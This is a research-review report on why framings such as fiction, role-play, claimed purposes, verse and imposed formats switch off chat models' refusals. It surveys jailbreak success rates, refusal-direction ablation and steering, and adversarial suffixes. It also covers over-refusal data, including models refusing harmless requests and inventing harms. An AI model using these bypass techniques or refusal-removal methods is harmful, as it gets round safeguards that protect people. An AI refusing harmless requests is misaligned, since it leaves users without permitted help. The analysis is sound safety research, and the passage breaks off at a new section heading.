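# Why rewording a harmful request can switch off a chat model's refusal

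## Refusal, rewording and what has to be explained

Chat models are large language models trained to hold a conversation. Developers also give them safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud or a weapon. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests too, but this report is about harmful ones. Safety training works well when a harmful request is stated plainly. But a model that refuses the plain version sometimes answers when the same request is presented as part of a story, as lines for a character, or as a gap to fill in a technical document.

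A request's framing is the wording and context around it, which can change while what is asked stays the same. The failure is odd because the prompt often still contains the full text of a request that the model refused before. Something must differ between the model's reading of the request and the start of its reply, and researchers can look for it directly in models whose weights are public.

A rewording made for this purpose is usually called a jailbreak. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sorted the replies to such prompts into refusals, on-topic answers, and a remainder in which the model misunderstood the prompt or went off topic. When they disguised requests with a simple letter-substitution cipher, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, refused 22 per cent of them, answered 16 per cent, and gave unclear replies to the other 62 per cent. Counting every non-refusal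 as a success would have given a success rate of 78 per cent instead of 16. Harmful compliance, meaning a response that gives the harmful content asked for, therefore has to be measured separately from refusal.

### Types of framing and their measured effect

Most framings belong to one of four types. Fiction and role-play give the model a scene to write or a character to voice. A claimed purpose gives a reason for asking, such as teaching or historical research. A change of tense or style rewrites the request itself, from the present tense into the past or from prose into verse. An imposed answer format requires the reply to take a particular form, such as a data structure or an encyclopaedia entry. Actual prompts freely combine these types. Ciphers and other encodings are similar, but they hide the words of the request, which the four types need not do.

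Wei and colleagues tested the leading systems of spring 2023 on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer, or the range of shares where they tried several prompts of one type.

| Framing | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Role-play | 0–75% | 0–9% |
| Style: short words only | 22% | 25% |
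| Style: verse | 12% | 12% |
| Format: data structure | 34–53% | 0–9% |
| Format: encyclopaedia article | 38–50% | 0% |

These models are long out of date, but the variation in their results is still instructive. Role-play prompts ranged from useless to the strongest single framing in the table, on the same model and the same requests, so the type of framing predicts its effect poorly. The model matters as much. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role-play, and the model also refused a harmless control request that used the same role-play.

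In a later, larger test, Bisconti and colleagues (2025) tried harmful requests written in verse on 25 frontier models and found that they succeeded at up to 18 times the rate of requests in prose. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) cites their work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a harmless-response rate of 96.34 per cent on single harmful requests in seven languages, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation). With the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the rate was 98.54 per cent. Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts and found that in several domains the failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or role-play, though the rates themselves do not isolate the effect of framing. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, published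 in September, describes a similar weakness to claimed purposes. Reviewers thought the model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor when a request was presented as an academic or historical exercise, though they did not find the pattern to be pervasive. That model's rate without a system prompt was lower, at 94.67 per cent, mostly because it would decline an explicit request about drugs and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm.

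A study that the evaluation firm Vals published on 17 November 2026 found a much larger effect. According to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, the researchers generated nearly 200 drone-style views of a fictional battlefield and asked current models to mark military targets. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6 per cent of its responses. When the researchers presented the scene as a video game, it did so in 92 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate rose from 36 to 82 per cent. An increase of 86 percentage points is large for a change in how the setting is described, but the measure counts marked targets, so a response that marked nothing was not necessarily a refusal. Unlike a change of tense, a game framing, if true, would also change what the request means.

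A framing can remove a refusal only if the model refuses the request without it. In another of the Vals tests, on satellite images, Claude Opus 5.5 marked a school as a potential target in 22 of 32 trials without the game framing and in 23 of 32 with it. Any study of what framings do therefore has to start with requests that the model refuses when they are worded plainly.

### How training produces refusal, and two ideas about why it fails

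A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge, varied collection of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its abilities, including harmful ones. Developers then fine-tune it by adjusting the same weights on a much smaller set of examples and ratings that reward following instructions and refusing harmful requests. This training shifts the weights until the words that open a refusal become the most probable continuation of certain prompts, without anyone writing a rule into the model.

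*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a typical safety-training response into a refusal statement, which is short and formulaic, and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the particular request. The refusal statement is much the same whether the user asked about poison or fraud, so a model could learn when to produce it from rough cues, without learning much from the reasons. Zhang and colleagues point to a related finding by Qi and colleagues (2025), that safety training mostly affects the first few words of the reply. Those words influence the rest because the model writes one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A reply that opens with an apology therefore tends to continue as a refusal, while one that opens with agreement seldom becomes a refusal later.

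Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why this training fails, and most later work starts from them. They called one of them competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these against each other. The conflict is visible in the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on whose method GPT-4 builds. In simplified form the training maximises

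R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · L

where R is the average score that the model's answers get from a learned model of human preferences, KL(π ‖ π₀) measures how far the model π has moved from the model π₀ it started as, and L is how well it still predicts pretraining text. The weights β and γ set the balance. Only R rewards refusing. The other two terms hold the model near its old behaviour, which was to continue whatever text it got.

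If the hypothesis is right, a framing should work by making refusal score badly under the other objectives, and details of the framing that affect this score should matter. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4. An instruction to open the reply with an agreeable phrase led to on-topic answers for 22 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 6 per cent when the phrase was a neutral greeting. Rules that forbade the usual language of refusal led to on-topic answers for 25 per cent, and the opposite rules for none. On Claude v1.3, the agreeable opening produced no on-topic answers, while the rules against refusal language produced 16 per cent and their opposites none, so only the result for the rules carried over.

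Their other hypothesis is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs on which it never learned to refuse. The clearest evidence came from a standard text encoding that turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of harmful requests in that form and Claude v1.3 answered 38 per cent. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 per cent, and 91 per cent of its replies were unclear, because it could not read the encoding. The other two models were vulnerable because they could. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

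Later work still uses both ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques the model resists individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines both ideas by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered, but acknowledges that the specific reasons why safeguards fail are still not sufficiently understood.

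The two hypotheses describe training, and they overlap when applied to real framings. A harmful request inside a short story sets instruction-following against safety, which is competing objectives. Safety training may also have barely covered requests in that form, which is mismatched generalisation. Either description is compatible with several different events inside the model, and Wei and colleagues could not examine these because they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 and Claude. They called their own confirmation indirect and left to future research the question of whether the results of safety training could be read from a model's internals.

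### Over-refusal: the same sensitivity in the other direction

Rewording can remove refusal from harmful requests and add it to harmless ones, so refusal does not depend only on what a request asks for. Over-refusal, declining a harmless request, became a research subject with *XSTest* (2023), a set of 250 safe questions that contain alarming words or phrasing. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 per cent of them. A model from the French company Mistral fully refused 0.8 per cent, but 9.6 per cent when its developers' guardrail instructions were added to the system prompt. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) cites the explanation given with *XSTest*, lexical overfitting, which means that the model has become sensitive to certain words instead of to meaning. Newer collections such as the one in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) cover twelve kinds of safe prompt, including figurative language, and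 conversations in which a model refuses a harmless step after carrying out the earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues have since measured how much a single word changes refusal rates in eight open models with roughly one to 27 billion parameters. They added one unrelated, harm-related word to the end of prompts that all eight models had answered, and refusal rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one ordinary word with a synonym that had no harmful associations, which lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that played no part in the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

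In a further test on one model, the researchers appended strongly charged words to harmless prompts. In nearly all the resulting refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so some over-refusal is misreading rather than a reflex to vocabulary. The words that lower refusal are also not the ones common sense would suggest. Single words suggesting authorisation, education or fiction, which the researchers picked by hand, had no reliable effect. Words that name a literary register lowered refusal of harmful requests by about 19 points and wrongful refusal of harmless ones by 30. Evidently, naming a style can be enough to lower refusal, but one word is not enough to establish a claimed purpose or a fictional scene. The tests mainly labelled explicit refusal, so the 19-point drop does not measure harmful compliance.

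Developers face a trade-off between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* cites the OR-Bench benchmark for a strong link across models between safety and over-refusal. The link persists in 2026, but safety gains now bring less over-refusal than before. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without the claude.ai system prompt. With the prompt, the harmless-response rate rose from 94.67 to 99.53 per cent, and refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34 per cent. Between models, the balance shifts in either direction. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but over-refuses more often. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model rarely over-refuses and has a slightly lower harmless-response rate than Opus 5. OpenAI had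 to adjust which high-risk requests the GPT-6.2 models refuse after their resistance to jailbreaks declined, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores refusal of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones together, and adds a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

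Over-refusal suggests that whatever triggers a refusal inside the model responds to a mix of a request's meaning and its surface form. The way a request is framed can therefore, in principle, affect the trigger through either.

### The parts of a model

A chat model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, this vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added, some of which may cancel. The model uses the resulting vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

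Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. The heads move information between positions, so a head at the end of the prompt can retrieve information from the position of a dangerous word. The feed-forward block transforms the information at each position separately. Refusal must involve moving information between positions, because the harm is in the request and the reply starts later. The assistant-start tokens, a few fixed tokens that introduce the reply, are the last tokens the model reads before it begins to answer. They are identical for every request, which makes them a convenient place to compare prompts.

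Researchers describe the contents of the residual stream in two ways. One is by directions. A direction is a line in the space of all possible residual-stream vectors, and the projection of a vector h on a direction of length one, r̂, is the number h · r̂. It measures how strongly the property that belongs to the direction is present. To find a direction for refusal, a researcher runs the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, averages the internal states of each group, and subtracts:

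r = mean(h on harmful requests) − mean(h on harmless requests)

The result, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction. Because it comes from averages, it may blend several things that happen to differ between the two groups.

The other description splits the vector into features. A feature is one unit of a learned dictionary, which breaks internal states into many parts that people can often interpret: a feature might respond to mentions of weapons, or to the start of a story. One kind of dictionary, the transcoder, learns to imitate what a feed-forward block computes. Its feature number i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines what the feature responds to, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which determines what it writes back. Its activation is

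aᵢ = σ(eᵢ · h)

where σ sets everything below a threshold to zero, and the block's output is approximately the sum of all aᵢdᵢ. On any given prompt about 99 per cent of the features in such a dictionary are silent, as Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, point out. Features also affect one another through the residual stream. If an active feature writes a vector that points against another feature's encoder, it lowers that feature's input. It is then a suppressor of that feature.

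Observing activations shows what accompanies refusal, but to find out what refusal depends on, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a feature by setting its activation to zero, or a direction r̂ by subtracting the projection onto it, which replaces the state h with h − (h · r̂)r̂. Steering adds to the state or scales part of it, for instance by replacing h with h + αr̂, where α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the projection is 3, so ablation gives (0, 4) and steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4). Both leave the second coordinate, which stands for everything else the state represents, unchanged.

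Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for refusing a set of prompts, by removing it and checking whether the refusals disappear. Steering tests whether a component is sufficient for refusal, by adding it and checking whether the model declines harmless requests. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If two features can each trigger a refusal alone, ablating either one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary even though the model refuses through one or the other. Conversely, ablating a feature that the model needs to understand English might stop it from refusing English requests, even though that feature has nothing to do with harm. Even a component that is both necessary and sufficient for refusal may not be what a given rewording changed.

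### Two questions about the same failure

How a model carries refusal is a separate question from how a framing weakens it. The model may carry refusal in one direction or in many features, and the framing may weaken it through one suppressing feature or through many small inhibitory interactions. Any combination is possible. For example, all refusals might pass through one direction near the end of the model, while dozens of weak influences reduce the signal that reaches it. Or refusal might rest on many features, with a single feature for fiction suppressing them all.

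Refusal can depend on a single direction and still be produced by many features. Suppose ten features each write a vector with a component of 0.5 along the refusal direction, for a total of 5. Removing the direction removes all ten contributions and the model stops refusing, while ablating one feature only lowers the total to 4.5. Researchers could therefore report either a single point of control or redundancy in the same model, depending on which experiment they ran.

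An invented example shows why the weakening needs its own investigation. Suppose refusal depends on one safety feature. Its drive is the input that pushes it towards activating, and its suppression is the total negative influence from other active components. The feature activates when drive minus suppression exceeds 2. A plain harmful request gives a drive of 5 and no suppression, so the feature activates and the model refuses. A framing that removes the refusal could do so in at least three ways.

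| What the framing does | Drive | Suppression | Difference | Feature | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request) | 5 | 0 | 5 | fires | no repair needed |
| Cuts the drive | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | silent | make the framed request drive the feature again |
| Adds suppression | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | silent | remove or weaken the suppressors |
| Breaks the link to later layers | 5 | 0 | 5 | fires | restore the feature's effect on later layers |

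When the framing cuts the drive, the model no longer represents the request as something this feature responds to. Training on additional harmful requests in that framing is the natural remedy, and a search for suppressors will find nothing to remove. When the framing adds suppression, the request drives the feature as strongly as before, and suppression only has to fall below 3 for the refusal to return. Swain and Dutta propose that jailbreaks work partly in this way. When the link to later layers fails, the feature still activates normally, but strengthening it may achieve nothing because its output no longer affects the reply. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports a pattern of this general kind for role-play, in which harm is still distinguishable at the request but more weakly where the answer begins.

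A researcher can't tell weak drive from added suppression by looking at the feature's activation, which is zero in both cases. In the example, even the difference is the same, 1.5. The problem is worse in a real model, because the feature's encoder reads the residual stream as a single sum that already includes the suppressors' contributions. To recover the 5 and the 3.5, a researcher has to trace how much each earlier component contributed. Forcing the feature on would restore refusal in both cases, so successful steering doesn't show whether weak drive or added suppression was the cause.

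Suppressors are harder to identify when several act together. If a single feature supplies a suppression of 3.5, ablating it restores the refusal. But the same suppression may come from seven features that contribute 0.5 each. Ablating any one of them lowers suppression to 3 and raises the difference to exactly 2. The feature they suppress stays inactive, because the difference must exceed 2. A researcher who tests suppressors one at a time would therefore rule out all seven. Ablating any two together lowers suppression to 2.5, and the model refuses again.

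Reduced drive and added suppression can also combine to switch off a refusal when neither would do so alone. Suppose a framing cuts the feature's drive from 5 to 3.5 and adds suppression of 2. The reduced drive alone would still clear the threshold, and so would the full drive minus the suppression, which is 3. Together the two changes leave 1.5, which is too low to activate the feature. Undoing either change restores the refusal, so one research group could repair the model by raising the drive, another could repair it by removing the suppressor, and each could publish its half as the explanation.

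## Removing or adding a single refusal direction

The main evidence that refusal depends on one direction is an experiment with 13 open chat models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a refusal direction for each model. Removing it from the model's internal states largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

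### The experiment on 13 models

The models came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests on each model and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the template tokens that follow the request. The difference in means, r, at each layer and token position gave one candidate direction. They used another 32 requests of each kind to choose the candidate whose removal reduced refusals most, considering only candidates that caused refusals when added and barely changed the model's output on harmless requests when removed. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only represent the first word of a refusal.

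To remove the chosen direction, the researchers replaced each state h with h − (h · r̂)r̂ at every layer and token position, which prevented the model from representing that direction. To add it, they added r to h at every token position, but only at the layer r came from. Because r keeps its original length, adding it moves a harmless state by the average gap between the two groups.

They tested removal on 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench collection. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction made the models refuse less often and give unsafe answers. In a comparison of methods on Llama-3 8B, removal cut the share of replies containing a typical refusal phrase from 95 to 1 per cent, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe from 97 to 15 per cent. At least 14 per cent of the replies after removal were therefore judged safe even though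 they contained no typical refusal phrase. One model, for instance, answered a request for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round.

In tests on 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction made models refuse. A Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because they could be dangerous, and it called a list of verbs in the present continuous illegal and unethical. It invented a harm to go with the refusal, so it was evidently doing more than producing a stock phrase. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may represent harm or danger rather than refusal, as Anthropic has also suggested of such directions. In the four models they checked, the direction was already strongly present on harmful prompts before any chat training, when a model does not refuse by default. Safety training may therefore have attached refusal to a distinction the model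 had learned earlier.

Removing the direction did little damage to the models' other abilities. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1 per cent on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse. A model without the direction could still write a refusal sentence when asked to, so the intervention affects something more abstract than the words of a refusal.

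One result in the same work fits the single-direction account less well. The researchers permanently removed the direction from several models and tested them on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9 per cent of the requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 4.4 per cent under its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Something in that model could still prevent harmful answers after the refusal direction was gone. The Qwen models complied at about the same rate with or without their own short system prompt, and giving two of them Llama-2's guidelines lowered the rate by only a few percentage points. Arditi and colleagues think that Llama-2 may respond more to system prompts in general.

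A replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found a large but incomplete effect. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent and left refusals of harmless ones at zero. When the researchers plotted the model's internal states, harmless requests it had wrongly refused lay among the ones it had answered, so this direction does not seem to explain those refusals.

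### Why one direction can contain several features

That a model stops refusing when it loses one direction doesn't mean that one feature carries refusal, as the earlier example of ten features showed. The same holds when the features have nothing in common geometrically. Suppose three features write the vectors a, b and c into the residual stream. The vectors have length one and are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. The first feature might respond to violence, the second to illegality and the third to deception. All three are active on every harmful request in the researcher's set and on none of the harmless ones, so the difference in means is

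r = a + b + c

and r̂ is r divided by √3. On a request that activates all three features, the projection h · r̂ is √3, and removal gives

(a + b + c) − √3 r̂ = 0

Removing the single direction r has deleted three features, because they always occur together and in the same proportions. Adding r to a harmless request would likewise switch on all three. Neither test can distinguish this model from one in which a single feature produces refusal.

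The difference appears on a request that activates only a. Its projection is 1/√3, and removal leaves

a − ⅓(a + b + c) = ⅔a − ⅓b − ⅓c

Two thirds of a remains, while b and c each go from 0 to −⅓. Whether the model still refuses depends on how later layers use these vectors. If they respond to a alone, and half its normal strength is enough, the model still refuses. If they respond to the sum of the three strengths, that sum is ⅔ − ⅓ − ⅓ = 0, and the model no longer refuses.

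Arditi and colleagues found that a single vector is enough to switch refusal off or on across a wide range of requests. Their interventions do not show how many features contribute to activation along that vector, or how framing affects those features, because the test requests were plainly worded. They selected for a vector that works, which does not rule out others, and they describe their result as an existence proof.

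### Other directions that also control refusal

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for a refusal direction by gradient descent instead of taking a difference in means. The search started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step to reduce an error. The error was large if the model still refused harmful requests when the vector was removed, if it still answered harmless ones when the vector was added, or if removing the vector changed its replies to harmless requests.

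On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, removing the learned directions suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference in means, and did less damage, with a drop in TruthfulQA scores that was 40 per cent smaller on average. So part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw came from other content in the averaged vector rather than from the loss of refusal. The two methods are not fully independent, because Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference in means to generate the target replies for their search.

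They then looked for whole sets of directions that work. A concept cone, as they call it, contains every vector of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are orthogonal vectors of length one and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. The search adjusted the b's until vectors sampled from the cone controlled refusal both when removed and when added. It found cones with several dimensions, each of which contains infinitely many refusal directions. TUM's *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, the project page at the Technical University of Munich, adds that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family appear to have cones of higher dimension.

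A cone does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Later layers might respond to only one direction, w, which lies halfway between b₁ and b₂. If the whole refusal signal lies along w, removing either vector halves it. If refusal needs more than half the usual signal, either removal stops it, and adding enough of either vector triggers it. Both vectors would then pass both tests even though the model uses only one direction. This explanation is less plausible for larger cones. With five vectors at equal angles to w, removing one takes away only a fifth of the signal, so refusal would have to fail with four fifths remaining.

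Wollschläger and colleagues also used a stricter test. Two orthogonal directions can still affect each other, because later layers may convert one into the other. They therefore call two directions representationally independent only if intervening on either one leaves the other unaffected across the layers. They found several refusal directions that meet this condition. Their independence is better evidence for separate mechanisms than a cone is, since it rules out the possibility that one works by changing another.

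Researchers still disagree about whether the extra directions matter in practice. *Exploring the multi dimensional refusal subspace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that removing one direction no longer works on recent models, especially those above 4 billion parameters, but removing several does. However, its example of one-direction removal failing completely is a 3-billion-parameter model, which fits poorly with the claim about size. Removing more directions can also damage other behavior. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), which also studied refusals caused by an instruction to refuse, removing three or five dimensions from Qwen2.5-3B began to make its replies incoherent. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) points out that finding refusal represented in several dimensions does not prove that several directions have to be removed. It cites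 a finding that in Llama-3-8B, smaller directions, such as one for role-play, modulate a single dominant one.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The three-feature example suggests that a better experiment would compute a separate direction for each reason a model declines requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. Six categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that the model is unable to fulfil or that treat it as human, two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one covers harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

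The resulting directions differed considerably. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are orthogonal. Several pairs were close to orthogonal. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. In Gemma, adding any one direction at high strength raised refusal to 92–100 per cent in the first group and 93–100 per cent in the second. The model became no better at telling the groups apart. The choice of direction mostly changed how Gemma refused. Some directions produced moral objections,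 while others produced terse confusion or reminders that the model is not human.

Figures this close to 100 per cent are weak evidence of a common mechanism, because any intervention strong enough to make a model refuse everything would produce them. Refusal and over-refusal also rose together at lower strengths, which is better evidence, although directions unrelated to safety needed more strength to bring the rates close to 100 per cent. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left both rates at about 50 per cent, where they had started.

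The directions differed much more clearly when they were removed. The table gives the share of previously refused prompts, pooled across categories, that each model no longer refused.

| Model | Direction from one category | Direction from all 11 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14.1% | 81.1% |

Removing most single-category directions eliminated few refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories eliminated most of them. The paper's description of the main safety direction is hard to reconcile with its figures. According to the text, removing this direction made safety refusals collapse and left 30 to 50 per cent of non-safety refusals in place, but in the pooled results it eliminated between 1.8 and 14.1 per cent of refusals. This discrepancy does not affect the result for the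 mixed direction.

A simple model reproduces the main pattern. In it, a request of category i produces the state s + uᵢ, where s is common to all 11 categories and uᵢ is specific to category i, and all these vectors are orthogonal and have length one. Any two category directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the measured range. Removing one category's direction from a request in another leaves half of s, which may be enough for a refusal. The mixed direction contains s at full strength and each uᵢ at one eleventh, and removing this direction deletes s completely. If the categories had nothing in common, removing the mixed direction would delete only one eleventh of the signal on any request, which could hardly stop 70 to 87 per cent of refusals. The categories must therefore share something substantial, but s could itself be a sum of several features.

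Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part in Gemma and Llama, for which they had suitable sparse autoencoders. These are dictionaries that learn to rebuild the residual stream from a few active features. For each category, they compared how often each feature was active just before the reply on refused harmful prompts and on answered harmless ones, then selected the ten features with the largest difference. A small core of these features recurred across categories, while many others, such as features for legal disclaimers, belonged to only one or a few. Adding the average of the ten decoder vectors raised refusal and over-refusal much as the earlier directions had, while random sets of features had far weaker effects.

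This supports the idea that many features act through a common control, with some reservations. In Llama, the averaged features for help with crime raised refusal of harmless prompts to 98 per cent but refusal of harmful ones only to 59 per cent, so the two rates do not always move together. Some shared features seemed to represent harm in one dataset and missing abilities in another. The analysis also covered only the token position just before the reply. Features that detect harm earlier, while the model reads the request, could feed into the shared core without appearing in it.

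### Models that reason before they answer

All the experiments so far assume that refusal is settled by the time a model begins its reply. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and whether they refuse can change as they write it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full harmful compliance.

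Fixing the chain of thought reduced the average spread of scores in all four models, which shows that the prompt alone does not determine the outcome. In a DeepSeek model based on Llama, the standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused. On some prompts, the first sentence of the chain was enough to decide the outcome in the DeepSeek model. Of two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to refusal in every run and the other to compliance in almost every run.

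Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed two difference-in-means directions for each model, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. The two generally had low cosine similarity, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, removing a direction raised the mean score to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and the direction.

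A larger test on 487 prompts looks more favourable to the single-direction view. The refusal rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from 93.4 per cent to 7 per cent or less with either direction. But this measure counts a refusal only when the mean score across runs is below 0.4, so it can miss prompts that a model still refuses in half its runs.

Removal also harmed performance more than it did in ordinary chat models. Scores on mathematics, science and general reasoning typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent in relative terms. In the smaller test, one of the two removals raised the share of GPT-OSS-20B's generations left unfinished from 2.4 to 40 per cent. In these models, a direction that separates refusal from compliance seems to carry information that the model also needs for reasoning. The comparison covers only four models, three of which learned to reason by imitating a larger one, so the findings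 may not hold for reasoning models in general.

### What can weaken the direction

Arditi and colleagues also examined one way a prompt can reduce a model's activation along the refusal direction without any change to the model. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparently meaningless text, found by automated search, that stops a model from refusing when it follows a harmful request. They tested one such suffix on their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, to check whether added text alone was the cause.

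At the last token before the reply, the refusal direction was strong for the plain instructions and stayed strong with random suffixes. The adversarial suffix weakened it until the model's state resembled that for a harmless request. To find out why, the researchers projected the output of each attention head onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. The adversarial suffix sharply reduced these contributions and shifted most of the heads' attention from the instruction, which contains the harmful content, to the suffix itself. Less information about the harm would then reach the last token before the reply.

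Refusal seems to weaken because these heads contribute less to it, rather than because other components suppress it, but the method favoured that finding. The researchers chose the heads whose output pushed most strongly towards refusal, so they could detect a drop in those heads' output but not new suppression from other components. They also did not restore the heads' attention to the instruction to check whether the refusal came back.

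The suffix is optimised nonsense, whereas the framings that ordinary users write, such as a story or a claimed purpose, give the model meaningful text to interpret. A story might draw attention away from the harmful words, as the suffix does, or it might leave attention unchanged and alter how the model interprets those words. A lower projection on the refusal direction would not show which had happened.

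Even for adversarial suffixes, the refusal direction is only a partial explanation. Arditi and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues (2023) had found a representation of harmfulness that these suffixes barely changed. The two findings are compatible if the model can still represent a request as harmful while the signal that leads to refusal weakens.

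## The same request with and without a framing

A framing could remove a refusal because the model no longer detects harm in the request, or because it still detects harm but this doesn't trigger a refusal. Researchers can tell which by running the request with and without the framing and measuring the model's harm signal separately from its refusal signal. Early work could measure only one signal, and its results were hard to interpret.

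### A harm signal that falls by varying amounts

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) gave 352 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, both plainly and in 25 types of jailbreak. They also had ChatGPT rewrite each request into a harmless one that kept most of its words. They subtracted each model's average internal state on the harmless versions from its average on the harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction. They then measured how closely the model's state at the end of each prompt aligned with that direction.

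Successful jailbreaks lowered this measure in most of the models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. The size of the drop did not track how often a jailbreak worked. Two jailbreaks that placed the request among unrelated writing tasks lowered the measure most, yet one of them worked on only 33 per cent of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen1.5 14B, an evil persona lowered it much less but worked on 97 per cent of requests.

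The different types of jailbreak had something in common. For each type, Ball and colleagues computed a vector representing the average change it made to the model's state. Subtracting one type's vector while the model ran stopped most attacks, including those of other types. On average, at most 14 per cent of previously successful attacks still worked, compared with 57 to 71 per cent when the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same length. They thought the jailbreaks probably all weakened the model's harm signal, but acknowledged that their evidence for this was correlational.

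Ball and colleagues also read the signal at a problematic position, the marker that ends the user's turn. This is one of the template tokens where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. After a harmful request, the model is usually about to refuse at that point, so the supposed harmfulness direction may partly measure the coming refusal. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead, the reductions became smaller in three of the four models.

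### Separating harmfulness from refusal

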